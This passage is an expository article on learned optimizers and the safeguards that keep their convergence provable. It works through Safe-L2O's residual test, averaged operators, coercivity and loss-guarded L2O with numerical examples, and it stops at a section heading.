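# Safeguarded learned optimizers with provable convergence guarantees

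## Learned optimizers and what it means for one to converge

An optimizer is a procedure for finding the input that minimizes a function. The function, or loss, might measure how badly a model fits its data or how much energy a robot uses to make a movement. The procedure starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it. The current guess is called the iterate, and the formula that produces the next iterate is called the update rule. Mathematicians have traditionally written update rules by hand and proved theorems about where the iterates end up. A learned optimizer is an update rule whose parameters are fitted to sample problems in a separate training process, so that the rule solves similar problems quickly.

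Learned optimizers are useful when someone has to solve nearly the same problem many times. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, give the example of robot control, where the controller must quickly solve a new optimization problem each time the robot's position or goal changes. They also name image restoration and sparse coding, the recovery of signals with few nonzero components from noisy measurements. Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, reconstructed low-dose CT images in 1.1 seconds with a learned scheme, while a hand-designed method needed about 14 seconds to reach the same accuracy. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) lists neural network training as another practical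 success, though large networks raise their own difficulties.

Learned optimizers gain this speed by replacing the steps of a hand-designed rule with trained components, but the rule's convergence proof then no longer applies. *Deep FlexQP* (2025), a paper on a learned solver for constrained problems, describes formal guarantees for learned optimizers as an open challenge. Researchers have tried to restore guarantees by testing each learned step and falling back on a proven rule when the test fails, by limiting how far a learned step may depart from a proven one, by training only the parts of an algorithm that can change without invalidating its proof, and by settling for a statistical bound. The question of guarantees also arises for meta-learned agents, which learn while acting in an environment, using a learning method that was itself produced by training.

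### Gradient descent on a parabola

The standard hand-designed rule is gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(x) collects the slopes of f at x in every coordinate direction and points toward the steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the iterate after k steps and α > 0 is the step size. For f(x) = x², which has its minimum at 0, the gradient is 2x and the rule becomes xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 2α)xₖ. With α = 0.25, each step halves the iterate, so from 8 it moves to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and on toward 0. With α = 1.25, each step multiplies the iterate by −1.5, so from 8 it moves to −12, 18 and −27, and the loss climbs from 64 to 729 in three steps. Each of these steps goes in the right direction but overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it began. With α = 1, the iterate alternates between 8 and −8 forever.

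### What the proofs assume about the function

The limit on the step size depends on how sharply the function bends. A function is L-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

The double bars stand for length. For x² the smallest such L is 2. From smoothness alone, Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, derives an inequality for a single step of gradient descent:

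f(x − α∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(x)‖²

The factor in brackets is positive as long as α is below 2/L. For x² this limit is 1, the value at which the iterate began to bounce. When α is below the limit, every step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. If the loss has a lowest value, the total reduction is finite, so the gradients must shrink to zero. Many proofs for hand-designed rules likewise show that each step lowers the loss by a guaranteed amount, then use the fact that the total decrease is bounded. An update rule trained without constraints has no such guarantee.

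A point where ∇f(x) = 0 is a stationary point. It need not be a minimum. For example, x³ has a stationary point at 0 but takes lower values to the left of it. Weissmann notes that, without further assumptions on the function, convergence to a stationary point is the most one can expect from gradient descent.

Convexity removes this gap between stationary points and minima. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

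f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y) for all x, y and all t between 0 and 1

Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum. A convex function can still be almost flat around its minimum, which makes progress there slow. Strong convexity excludes this by requiring the function to curve upward at least as much as a parabola of curvature μ > 0:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y

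The angle brackets stand for the inner product. A continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimizer. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, show that gradient descent approaches it much faster than convexity alone guarantees. The ratio L/μ, called the condition number, measures how hard the problem is. For x², both constants equal 2, so the ratio is 1, which is the easiest case.

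### Meta-training

Meta-training is the outer training process that fits the parameters of a learned optimizer. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a problem f at random from a family of sample problems, together with a starting point.
2. Run the update rule from there for a fixed number of steps K and keep the iterates x₁ to x_K.
3. Score the run with a weighted sum of the losses along the way, w₁f(x₁) + … + w_K f(x_K).
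4. Work out how the score would change if each parameter of the rule changed slightly, and adjust the parameters to lower it.

Over many rounds the parameters drift toward values that make the average score small.

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues built the best-known early example in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). Their update rule was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. It took in the gradient for one coordinate at a time and output the change to that coordinate. Every coordinate used the same parameters but had its own memory, so a very small network could handle problems with tens of thousands of variables.

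They gave the loss at every step a weight of 1. Scoring only the last loss would have matched the real goal more closely, but partial runs would then have given no information about how to adjust the rule. This mattered in their experiments with quadratic functions and handwritten digits, where they computed adjustments over stretches of 20 steps within runs of 100.

The learned rule beat four standard optimizers, each with a tuned step size, on random ten-dimensional quadratics and on training a small network to recognize handwritten digits. It kept its lead when the digit runws were extended to 200 steps, and when the digit network had 40 hidden units instead of 20 or a second hidden layer. It failed when the network's activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input, was changed from a sigmoid to a ReLU. Plots of its updates on another task, restyling images,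 showed that at some steps a larger gradient produced a larger update, while Adam, one of the standard optimizers, responded in the opposite direction. The meta-training score permits such steps if the later losses are low, but a proof that depends on a decrease at every step does not cover them.

### Why a good score does not establish convergence

On f(x) = x², gradient descent with α = 0.25 halves the iterate at each step. A second rule halves the iterate and then subtracts 0.01. Starting from 8, the losses over the first five steps add up to 21.31 for gradient descent and 21.11 for the second rule, so meta-training on this task would favor the second rule. But the second rule converges to −0.02, where the halving and subtraction cancel out, instead of to the minimum at 0. From the tenth step onward, gradient descent is closer to 0 and still improving.

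Training missed the defect for three reasons. The horizon was finite, so nothing after step five could affect the score. The sample of problems was narrow. The extra push worsens the score to 21.52 from a start at −8, but no training run started there. Finally, the runs never got close enough to the minimum to reveal the fault. After five steps the iterate was still 0.23 away, where a push of 0.01 does no visible harm. A richer sample would expose this defect, but no finite set of finite runs can rule out every defect of this kind.

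Häusner and colleagues saw a learned optimizer stall beyond its training horizon in a realistic setting. They trained an eight-step scheme to recover 100 × 100 matrices from 40 percent of the entries, some of them corrupted. Through step 8, its loss was 1.4 to 15 times closer to the optimum than that of the best hand-designed competitor. They then ran it for more steps, reusing the networks from the last trained step. The scheme improved until about step 14 and then stalled, while two hand-designed methods kept improving and overtook it at steps 20 and 29. Researchers have also seen a trained optimizer diverge late in a run, which is a worse failure than stalling.

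Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, set out two conditions that a learned optimizer should meet on convex problems. The update must vanish at a minimizer, at least in the limit of many steps, and the iterates must approach some minimizer. Gradient descent meets the first condition for any step size, because the gradient is zero at a minimizer, and the second when the step size is suitable. An unrestricted neural network need not meet either. The constant push of 0.01 in the example above violates the first condition, and no term in the meta-training score penalizes this directly. Liu and colleagues also point out that unrestricted rules tend to overfit their training problems, which is consistent with the failure of the 2016 optimizer on ReLU networks.

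### Four kinds of guarantee

The phrase "convergence guarantee" covers several different statements, and papers on learned optimizers do not all prove the same one.

Asymptotic convergence means that the iterates approach a solution in the limit, with no claim about any finite number of steps. For example, Weissmann proves that if gradient descent runs on an L-smooth function with a fixed step size below 2/L, and the iterates keep returning arbitrarily close to some point, then that point is stationary. A rule could make no useful progress for a million steps and still satisfy an asymptotic guarantee. *Deep FlexQP* classifies two kinds of method as giving asymptotic guarantees: safeguards, which are tests that reject bad learned steps, and methods that keep the iterates near those of a proven algorithm.

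A worst-case rate adds speed, and it holds for every function in a stated class. For a function that is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with minimizer x⋆ and a step size α of at most 1/L, Garrigos and Gower prove

‖xₖ − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − αμ)ᵏ ‖x₀ − x⋆‖²

This is linear convergence, meaning that the error stays below a constant times a fixed factor, smaller than one, raised to the number of steps. With a condition number of 100 and α = 1/L, the factor is 0.99, and about 920 steps are enough to bring the iterate 100 times closer to the minimizer. Without strong convexity, the rate is much weaker. The gap between the current loss and the lowest one is at most ‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(2αk), so making this bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps. Both rates imply that the loss converges to its minimum, but an asymptotic convergence result does not imply a rate.

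Someone who can afford only ten steps wants a bound after a fixed number of steps, and here constants matter that a rate can leave loose. Kim (2024), in *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent*, settled the exact value for gradient descent. For convex L-smooth functions and the step size 1/L, the loss after N steps exceeds the minimum by at most

L‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(4N + 2)

and for some function the two sides are equal, so no smaller bound is possible. With L = 2 and a start 8 units from the minimizer, ten steps leave a gap of at most 3.05. The general rate in the previous paragraph gives 6.4 for the same case. On x² itself, a step size of 1/L lands on the minimum in a single step. The bound has to cover the hardest function in the class, and most users never meet that function.

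A guarantee that holds with high probability over a family of problems covers the problems likely to occur in practice rather than the hardest function. Sambharya and Stellato tested a hand-designed solver on deblurring images of handwritten letters. They measured success by how far one more step would move the iterate. By their best estimate of the worst case, the solver could need 80,932 steps to bring this distance below 0.01. Using 1,000 sample problems, they showed with more than 99 percent confidence that at least 30 percent of such problems need no more than 270 steps. The observed number was 217. With 10 samples, the bound was 383.

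Such a bound is calculated by counting the solver's failures on a sample of problems. If the solver succeeds on all 1,000 sampled problems, the formula that Sambharya and Stellato use limits the failure rate on unseen problems to about 1 percent, with 99.99 percent confidence. If the sample had only 10 problems and the solver succeeded on all of them, the limit would be 63 percent at the same confidence. The limit stays above zero even when the solver never fails on the sample.

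For a learned optimizer the count needs a correction, because training has already fitted the rule to the sampled problems, and performance on them may not be representative of performance on unseen ones. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) addresses this with a PAC-Bayes bound on average performance over unseen problems. The bound holds with a stated confidence and can be computed from the training problems. It typically includes a penalty for how far training moved the parameters from their values before any data was used.

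Such a bound does not cover distribution shift, where the problems met in use differ from those in meta-training. It can also be correct but too loose to be useful. Häusner and colleagues derived a high-probability bound on how far their learned scheme's loss is from the optimum after a fixed number of steps. When they put in estimated constants for CT reconstruction and for matrix completion, the bound was too large to rule anything out in either case, even though the scheme performed well.

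## Testing a learned step by its fixed-point residual

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Safe-L2O, a safeguarded method for convex problems (L2O is short for "learning to optimize"). A learned rule proposes each step, and the proposal becomes the next iterate if it passes a test. Otherwise, the method takes a hand-designed fallback step, which has its own convergence proof.

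Heaton and colleagues test a learned step by measuring how far the fallback would move the proposed point. This distance is zero exactly when the point is a solution, with or without constraints. A lower loss is a poor criterion when the problem has constraints, because an iterate that violates them can have a loss below the true minimum.

### Averaged operators and the Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem

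Let T(x) be the point that one step of the fallback method reaches from x. For gradient descent, T(x) = x − s∇f(x), where s is the step size. A fixed point of T is a point where T(x) = x. For gradient descent on a convex function, the fixed points are the minimizers. The fixed-point residual is the distance ‖x − T(x)‖, which can be computed without knowing the solution. For gradient descent, it equals the step size times the length of the gradient. Heaton and colleagues list nine standard methods whose steps can be written as such a T, including several for constrained problems.

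T is nonexpansive if it never moves two points farther apart:

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

This alone does not make repeated steps converge. *Learning to accelerate Krasnosel'skii-Mann fixed-point iterations with guarantees* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) gives the counterexample T(x) = −x, which preserves all distances. Gradient descent on x² with a step size of 1 applies this operator, which is why its iterates did not converge.

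The remedy is to go only part of the way. T is averaged if there is a nonexpansive Q and a number τ strictly between 0 and 1 such that

T(x) = (1 − τ)x + τQ(x)

If Q(x) = −x and τ = 1/4, then T(x) = x/2, and iterating T converges to 0 from any starting point. The gradient descent step on a convex L-smooth function is an averaged operator for every step size between 0 and 2/L.

The Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem, named after work by Krasnosel'skii in 1955 and Mann in 1953, covers all such operators. If T is averaged and has at least one fixed point, then the sequence x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on converges to a fixed point from any start. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every fixed point z:

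‖T(x) − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − ((1 − τ)/τ) ‖x − T(x)‖²

Each step reduces the squared distance to z by at least a fixed multiple of the squared residual. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the squared residuals have a finite sum and the residuals shrink to zero. The iterates stay in a bounded region, so a subsequence converges to a point p. The residual at p is zero, so p is a fixed point. The distance to p never increases, so the whole sequence converges to p.

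The residual itself never rises under T either. This follows from applying the nonexpansive property to the pair x and T(x):

‖T(x) − T(T(x))‖ ≤ ‖x − T(x)‖

Together, the two facts imply that after k steps the residual is at most a constant divided by √k, so making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. *Fast Krasnosel'skiĭ-Mann algorithm with a convergence rate of the fixed point iteration* (2022) adds momentum, which makes the residual shrink faster than 1/k.

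The plain method can be very slow. *SuperMann* (Themelis and Patrinos, 2016) gives the example of finding the common point of two thin wedges in the plane by projecting onto one and then the other. The wedges touch only at the origin, and their nearest edges have slopes of 0.2 and 0.3. Each round of two projections between those edges reduces the iterate's distance to the origin by less than 1 percent. A learned rule trained on many similar problems could cover most of that distance in one step.

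### The algorithm and a worked example

Safe-L2O needs a learned rule, an averaged fallback T, a constant α between 0 and 1, and a starting point x₁. It also keeps a reference value μ, which records how small the residual has recently been. (In this section μ is not the curvature constant of strong convexity.) The first reference value is the residual at the start, μ₁ = ‖x₁ − T(x₁)‖. Step k then goes as follows:

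1. Apply the learned rule to xₖ to get a proposal yₖ.
2. Compute the residual of the proposal, ‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖.
3. If this residual is at most αμₖ, accept the proposal and set xₖ₊₁ = yₖ. Otherwise set xₖ₊₁ = T(xₖ).
4. Compute the new reference value μₖ₊₁.

The test uses only the proposed point, so the learned rule can be any function. The rule can also have a fixed number of trained steps, because the fallback can continue from where the rule stops.

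Suppose T(x) = x/2, so the residual at x is |x|/2. The iteration starts at 8 with α = 0.9, and μ is updated to the new residual whenever that residual is at most αμ. The learned rule outputs 1, then −6, then 0.3.

| Step | Current iterate | μ | Limit 0.9μ | Proposal | Residual of proposal | Next iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (accepted) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −6 | 3 | 0.5 (fallback) |
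| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 (accepted) |

The method goes from 8 to 0.3 in three steps, while the fallback alone would have reached 1. If μ had stayed at its first value of 4, the method would have accepted −6, whose residual of 3 is below the limit of 3.6. At step 2, μ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the method rejected the proposal, because the 2020 rules apply the limit to the new iterate wherever it came from. The fallback's result of 0.5 has a residual of 0.25, which is low enough.

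### How the reference value follows progress

The simplest safeguard would require every step to improve on the last. Heaton and colleagues decided against this because good learned optimizers sometimes get worse for a few steps before reaching a better result. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, saw this when training neural networks with a learned optimizer. The loss typically rose considerably before it fell, and they found that the optimizer did not work without this initial rise.

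The reference value μ should therefore lag behind the residual, but not so far that the iterates oscillate widely and converge slowly. If it follows too closely, the safeguard blocks useful steps that temporarily raise the residual. Heaton and colleagues propose five rules for updating μ. Each leaves μ unchanged unless the new residual qualifies, meaning that it is at most αμ. The last column below shows μ under each rule if it starts at 4 and the next three residuals are 3, 1 and 0.5, again with α = 0.9.

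| Rule | New μ after a qualifying residual | μ after 3, 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric sequence | Old μ times a fixed factor θ (here 0.8) | 2.05 |
| Recent term | The qualifying residual itself | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic average | Average of the starting value and all qualifying residuals | 2.13 |
| Exponential moving average | θ times the residual plus (1 − θ) times old μ (here θ = 0.25) | 2.42 |
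| Recent maximum | Largest of the last m qualifying residuals (here m = 2) | 1 |

The current residual is 0.5 in every row. Under the recent-term rule, the next proposal must have a residual of 0.45 or less. Under the exponential moving average, the limit is 2.18, more than four times the current residual, so the residual can rise temporarily.

For the convergence proof, μ must go to zero if residuals qualify infinitely often. With the geometric sequence this is immediate, because each qualifying residual multiplies μ by θ. The recent-term rule multiplies μ by α or less. With the recent maximum, μ has dropped by at least a factor of α once m new residuals have replaced the old ones. For the exponential moving average, a qualifying residual is at most αμ, so the new value is at most (1 − θ(1 − α))μ. (The 2020 text prints this factor as θ(1 − α), a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

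The arithmetic average needs more care because each new residual has less weight than the one before. The j-th qualifying residual lowers μ by at least a fraction (1 − α)/(j + 1) of its current value. If μ stayed above some positive level forever, its total decrease would be at least a positive multiple of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. This is impossible because μ starts at a finite value, so μ must go to zero.

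However, μ can shrink very slowly. Heaton and colleagues used α = 0.99 in their experiments. At that value, if every qualifying residual equals the limit, the exponential moving average with θ = 0.25 needs 277 of them to halve μ, and the arithmetic average needs about 10³⁰. In practice, residuals usually fall well below the limit, but the proof doesn't require them to.

### Why the iterates approach a solution

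The proof, slightly rearranged here, splits into two cases.

Suppose first that the method accepts only finitely many learned steps. After the last one, it takes only fallback steps. The Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem applies from that point on, so the sequence converges to a solution.

Now suppose the method accepts learned steps infinitely often. Every accepted step produces a qualifying residual, so μ goes to zero. After an accepted step, the residual is at most α times the value μ had at that moment. Fallback steps never increase the residual, so this bound holds until the next accepted step, when a new bound replaces it. The residual of the whole sequence therefore goes to zero.

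To show that a small residual implies a small distance to the solutions, the 2020 proof also assumes coercivity, meaning that the residual grows without limit as x goes to infinity. Under this assumption, all points with a residual of at most 1 lie in some ball, and the iterates eventually stay inside it. For any ε > 0, the points of the ball that are at least ε from every solution form a closed and bounded set. The residual is continuous and never zero on this set, so it has a positive minimum there. Once the iterates' residual drops below that minimum, they must be within ε of a solution. Since ε was arbitrary, the iterates' distance to the solution set goes to zero.

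This argument doesn't use the training data, so the guarantee holds under distribution shift, for a badly trained rule, and even for random proposals. But it is only asymptotic. If finitely many learned steps are accepted, the last may come arbitrarily late. If infinitely many are accepted, μ may fall as slowly as the arithmetic average allows.

The distance to a solution also can't be judged well from the residual alone, without some knowledge of the problem. Martin and Belgioioso assume metric sub-regularity, which means that the distance to the solutions is at most κ times the residual for all points near a given solution. For gradient descent on a strongly convex function with step size 1/L, κ can be the condition number. If that number is 100, a residual of 0.01 guarantees only that the iterate is within 1 of the minimizer.

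### When coercivity fails

Without an assumption about distant points, a learned rule can pass the test forever and get nowhere. Consider

f(x, y) = √(x² + y²) − x

This function is convex, and its minimizers are the points with y = 0 and x ≥ 0. Along the line y = 1, it flattens out as x grows. Suppose the fallback is the proximal point method, which moves to the point that minimizes f plus half the squared distance moved. The points (100, 1), (1,000, 1) and (10,000, 1) then have residuals of about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. A rule that proposes these points in turn passes the test each time, but each point is exactly 1 away from the nearest solution.

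Heaton and colleagues note that adding (ε/2)‖x‖² to the loss, with a small ε > 0, restores coercivity by making the residual grow at infinity, though it also moves the solution slightly. They also note that coercivity can be replaced by the weaker assumption that the residual stays above some positive number far from the origin.

The weaker form matters for their own main test problem. LASSO, a standard formulation of sparse coding, estimates a vector x from measurements d by minimizing

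½‖Ax − d‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where A is a known matrix and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. When there are fewer measurements than unknowns, some directions have no effect on Ax. Along these directions the residual of the standard method stays bounded, so coercivity in the strict sense fails. But the penalty term makes the loss grow at least in proportion to ‖x‖, which keeps the residual away from zero, and the weaker assumption holds.

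For the version of the paper presented at the AAAI conference, Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the assumption by changing the test. They accept a proposal only if

‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖ + β‖yₖ − xₖ‖ ≤ αμₖ

with some β > 0. The new term charges for the length of the step. They also require μ to fall by at least a fixed factor with every accepted step, a requirement that the arithmetic average and the recent maximum do not meet, and they kept only the other three rules. The limits on accepted steps now shrink geometrically, so the total length of all accepted steps is finite. In the example above, the jumps of 900 units, 9,000 units and so on would exceed this total sooner or later.

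The change also strengthens the conclusion. In the 2020 version, the iterates approach the set of solutions but might drift along it forever if there are many. In the 2023 version, they converge to a single solution. Fallback steps never increase the distance to any solution, and accepted steps increase it by at most their own length. These lengths have a finite sum, so the distance to each solution converges. The iterates have an accumulation point, which must be a solution because the residual goes to zero. Since their distance to that solution converges, it must converge to zero.

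The bound on the total length is proportional to 1/β, so a tiny β still permits very long detours. In their experiments, Heaton and colleagues set β to zero, reasoning that a value below machine precision would not change the computation.

### Older safeguards

Researchers in classical optimization used residual tests before anyone applied them to learned rules. Newton-type methods can converge extremely fast near a solution but diverge far from it, so they too benefit from being paired with a slow, reliable method.

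Themelis and Patrinos's SuperMann method combines such fast steps with a Krasnosel'skii-Mann scheme and has three kinds of update. A "blind" update allows any step if the current residual has dropped to a set fraction of its value at the previous blind update. An "educated" update accepts a candidate whose residual is sufficiently smaller than the current one. When neither applies, a safeguard step reduces the distance to every solution. Safe-L2O replaces the fast direction with a learned rule, and this hierarchy of tests with a single trailing reference.

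Zhang, O'Donoghue and Boyd (2018), in *Globally Convergent Type-I Anderson Acceleration for Non-Smooth Fixed-Point Iterations*, safeguarded a different technique. Anderson acceleration extrapolates from the last several iterates instead of using only the latest, and it is often fast but can stall or become unstable. Zhang and colleagues permit the accelerated step only when the current residual is at most

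D‖x₀ − T(x₀)‖ / (n + 1)^(1+ε)

where n counts the accelerated steps so far and D and ε are positive constants. Otherwise they take an averaged step. These limits have a finite sum, so the accelerated steps can move the iterates only a finite distance in total, and the proof needs no coercivity. Zhang and colleagues state plainly that they prove convergence without a rate, and that the evidence for faster convergence comes from experiments. *Nonmonotone Globalization for Anderson Acceleration Using Adaptive Regularization* (2020) addresses the same instability with a scheme that does not insist on improvement at every step.

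Zhang and colleagues can test the current point instead of the proposed one because their accelerated steps are bounded in length. They regularize the extrapolation and restart it when recent steps become too similar, which keeps the step length below a fixed multiple of the residual. An unrestricted neural network has no such bound, so a small residual at the current point does not limit where the next point might be. Heaton and colleagues therefore evaluate the proposed point itself, and the 2023 β term limits the step length.

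### Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar problems

The main experiment used LASSO with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns. In the training problems, each entry of the hidden vector was nonzero with probability 0.1. The learned rule was ALISTA, a network with two trained numbers per step. The fallback was ISTA, the standard method for LASSO, which takes a gradient step on the squared term and then shrinks every entry toward zero. Heaton and colleagues trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 1,000, using α = 0.99 and the exponential moving average with θ = 0.25.

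On test problems like those in training, the safeguard never activated, so the guarded method produced the same iterates as the unguarded one and kept its speed. The safeguard also never activated for the other learned rules in the 2023 paper, each of which needed at most a tenth of the computation of its hand-designed counterpart.

In the unseen data, the probability of a nonzero entry was doubled to 0.2, and the nonzero values came from a wider distribution. Unguarded ALISTA diverged on this data, but the guarded version converged. During the trained steps, it used the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. After the last trained step, it used only ISTA.

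Other problems required the fallback more often. Heaton and colleagues trained a 20-step image-denoising network on 50,000 small image patches with Gaussian noise, then tested it on an image with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The method used the fallback intermittently from step 3 onward. They also replaced the squared error in LASSO with a sum of absolute errors and used a learned version of linearized ADMM, a method that splits a problem into simpler parts. It used the fallback on about 10 percent of the unseen problems at step 4 and 30 percent at step 5. When a network received a different matrix A with each problem, the method used the fallback intermittently after step 7. In all three experiments, the guarded method converged on the unseen data.

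The 2020 paper also reports a test on least-squares problems whose solutions cannot be negative. The learned rule performed about as well on unseen data as on familiar data, and the safeguard's fallback was never used. The problem had no penalty term and the matrix A stayed the same throughout, so the rule had learned very efficient updates for that matrix.

These results come from convex problems with at most a few hundred unknowns and shifts that the researchers chose themselves. They support the claim that the test can be lenient enough not to interfere with a good learned rule. The theorem guarantees eventual convergence, but only experiments can show how fast the method remains when it often uses the fallback.

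### The cost of each test

Testing a proposal means applying T to it, which for gradient descent requires the gradient at the proposed point. Vítků and colleagues count this as one extra gradient computation per step. This computation cannot run in parallel with the learned rule because it needs the rule's proposal as input.

On a fixed function, an implementation can avoid much of this extra computation by storing results. If the method accepts y as the next iterate, a gradient-based rule can reuse the gradient already computed there. If it then rejects the next proposal, it can fall back to the stored T(y). In the worked example, the test at step 1 computes T(1) = 0.5, which is the fallback step taken at step 2. Only the evaluations at rejected points are not reused. This usually doesn't work in neural network training, because each step estimates the gradient from a new batch of data.

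The user also has to tune the safeguard by choosing α, one of the update rules for μ and usually a further parameter such as θ. Heaton and colleagues suggest training the learned rule without a safeguard before comparing several safeguards on separate validation problems. They found the exponential moving average the most practical.

Vítků and colleagues tried Safe-L2O on a nonconvex problem, training a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The safeguard kept the learned optimizer from diverging late in the run. During the first 100 steps, however, the guarded version was much slower than the unguarded one, though faster than stochastic gradient descent, the fallback. The residual is a less reliable measure of progress here because a step can substantially lower a neural network's loss and still land where the gradient is larger. The test rejects such a step if the gradient exceeds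 the limit.

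## Comparing a learned step with a hand-designed one by loss

Vítků and colleagues compared Safe-L2O with their own safeguard, loss-guarded L2O. In loss-guarded L2O, a learned optimizer and a hand-designed fallback each compute a point, and the point with the lower loss becomes the next iterate. Unlike Safe-L2O's residual test, this rule has no threshold to set and no reference value to update.

In the deterministic version, which uses exact losses and gradients, step k goes as follows. (Here α is the step size again, and μ is the curvature constant of strong convexity.)

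1. Apply the learned rule to xₖ to get a proposal yₖ.
2. Take a gradient step from the same point, zₖ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ).
3. If f(yₖ) < f(zₖ), set xₖ₊₁ = yₖ. Otherwise set xₖ₊₁ = zₖ.

On f(x) = x² with α = 0.25, the gradient step from 8 leads to 4, where the loss is 16. A learned proposal of −3 has a loss of 9, so the optimizer takes it instead. The next gradient step leads from −3 to −1.5, where the loss is 2.25. The optimizer would now reject a learned proposal of 2, even though its loss of 4 is below the current 9, because a proposal must have a lower loss than the gradient step, not just the current iterate.

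Li and Lin used the same idea in 2015 for a hand-designed method, comparing an accelerated step, which uses momentum, with a plain one and keeping whichever had the lower loss. *Convergence Analysis of Proximal Gradient with Momentum for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) notes that this doubles the computation per iteration. *Efficient Inexact Proximal Gradient Algorithm for Nonconvex Problems* (2016) describes a variant that reduces computation by computing the plain step only when the accelerated step's loss is not far enough below a weighted average of past losses.

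### Ten steps per comparison

In neural network training, the loss is an average over a large dataset, but each step uses only a small random sample, called a minibatch. In this setting, Vítků and colleagues compare the optimizers over 10 steps instead of a single step. Both optimizers start from the current iterate and use the same 10 minibatches. The guard then estimates the loss at each endpoint by averaging over 10 new minibatches, and the endpoint with the lower average becomes the next iterate.

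A guard that evaluated each step separately would reject the learned optimizer's early steps, which usually raise the loss, so the later fall would never happen. Averaging the loss over 10 new minibatches reduces sampling noise. Without this averaging, the guard switched between the learned and hand-designed optimizers at the wrong times, and training became very unstable.

Vítků and colleagues list needing less computation as an advantage of their method over Safe-L2O. This is clearly true of the deterministic version, where both proposals use the same gradient and the comparison adds only two loss evaluations, which take less computation than gradients. With 10-step stretches, the two runs are at different points after the first step, so each needs its own gradients. Ten steps of progress then take about 20 gradient computations and 20 loss evaluations, which is no less computation than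 Safe-L2O's two gradients per step. But the two runs can proceed in parallel, unlike Safe-L2O's test.

### The convergence proof and its step-size condition

The next iterate is never worse than the gradient step, so on an L-smooth loss it inherits the guaranteed decrease of gradient descent:

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(zₖ) ≤ f(xₖ) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

This holds whatever the learned rule proposes. If f is also μ-strongly convex, the gradient cannot be small while the loss is still high. Minimizing both sides of the strong convexity inequality over y gives

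‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f⋆)

where f⋆ is the lowest loss. Combining the two inequalities gives

f(xₖ₊₁) − f⋆ ≤ [1 − 2αμ(1 − αL/2)] (f(xₖ) − f⋆)

With α = 1/L, the factor in square brackets is 1 − μ/L, which is 0.9 for a condition number of 10. Each step multiplies the gap to the lowest loss by at most this factor, so by strong convexity the iterates converge to the minimizer. If the losses are exact and compared once every 10 steps, the same argument gives a factor of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, per comparison, even if the loss rises in between. This is linear convergence. Safe-L2O's theorem gives no rate, but it also covers constrained problems and convex losses that are not strongly convex.

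The published theorem is stricter and requires a step size below both 2/L and 2μ. The 2μ limit comes from a slip in the appendix, which uses the factor 1/(2μ) instead of 2μ in the bound on the gradient. For f(x) = 0.01x², both L and μ are 0.02. A step size of 50 reaches the minimum in one step, but the printed condition permits only step sizes below 0.04, which move the iterate less than 0.1 percent of the way. The limit also depends on the units of the loss, because multiplying f by a constant above 1 raises 2μ and lowers 2/L. With the correct factor, the theorem requires only a step size below 2/L. The slip also makes the printed rate too optimistic when μ is below one half.

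The theorem also covers a fallback that uses minibatch gradients, provided that the gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance, and that the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/k. This part of the proof contains the same slip, but correcting it changes only the constants. In the experiments, Vítků and colleagues used a faster decay, with the step size at step t proportional to (t/τ + 1)^(−1.5). They state that any power between 0 and 2 preserves the guarantee, but the step sizes have a finite sum when the power is above 1. At their usual τ of 50,000, that sum is about 100,000 times the initial step size, so the fallback could stop short of the minimum on a very flat loss.

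Without convexity, the first inequality still shows that the gradients go to zero if the loss has a lowest value. Vítků and colleagues state in a footnote that the method then converges to a local minimum, but their argument doesn't prove this. For example, if the method starts at a saddle point and every learned proposal is worse, it never moves. *Learning to optimize by multi-gradient for multi-objective optimization* (Yang, Yang and Tang, 2023) proves the weaker conclusion for several losses at once. Its method compares two proposals by the change in whichever loss does worst. With exact gradients and a step size below 2/L, the method approaches the condition where no direction lowers every loss at once. For a single loss, this condition means the gradient is zero.

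### How noise breaks the guarantee

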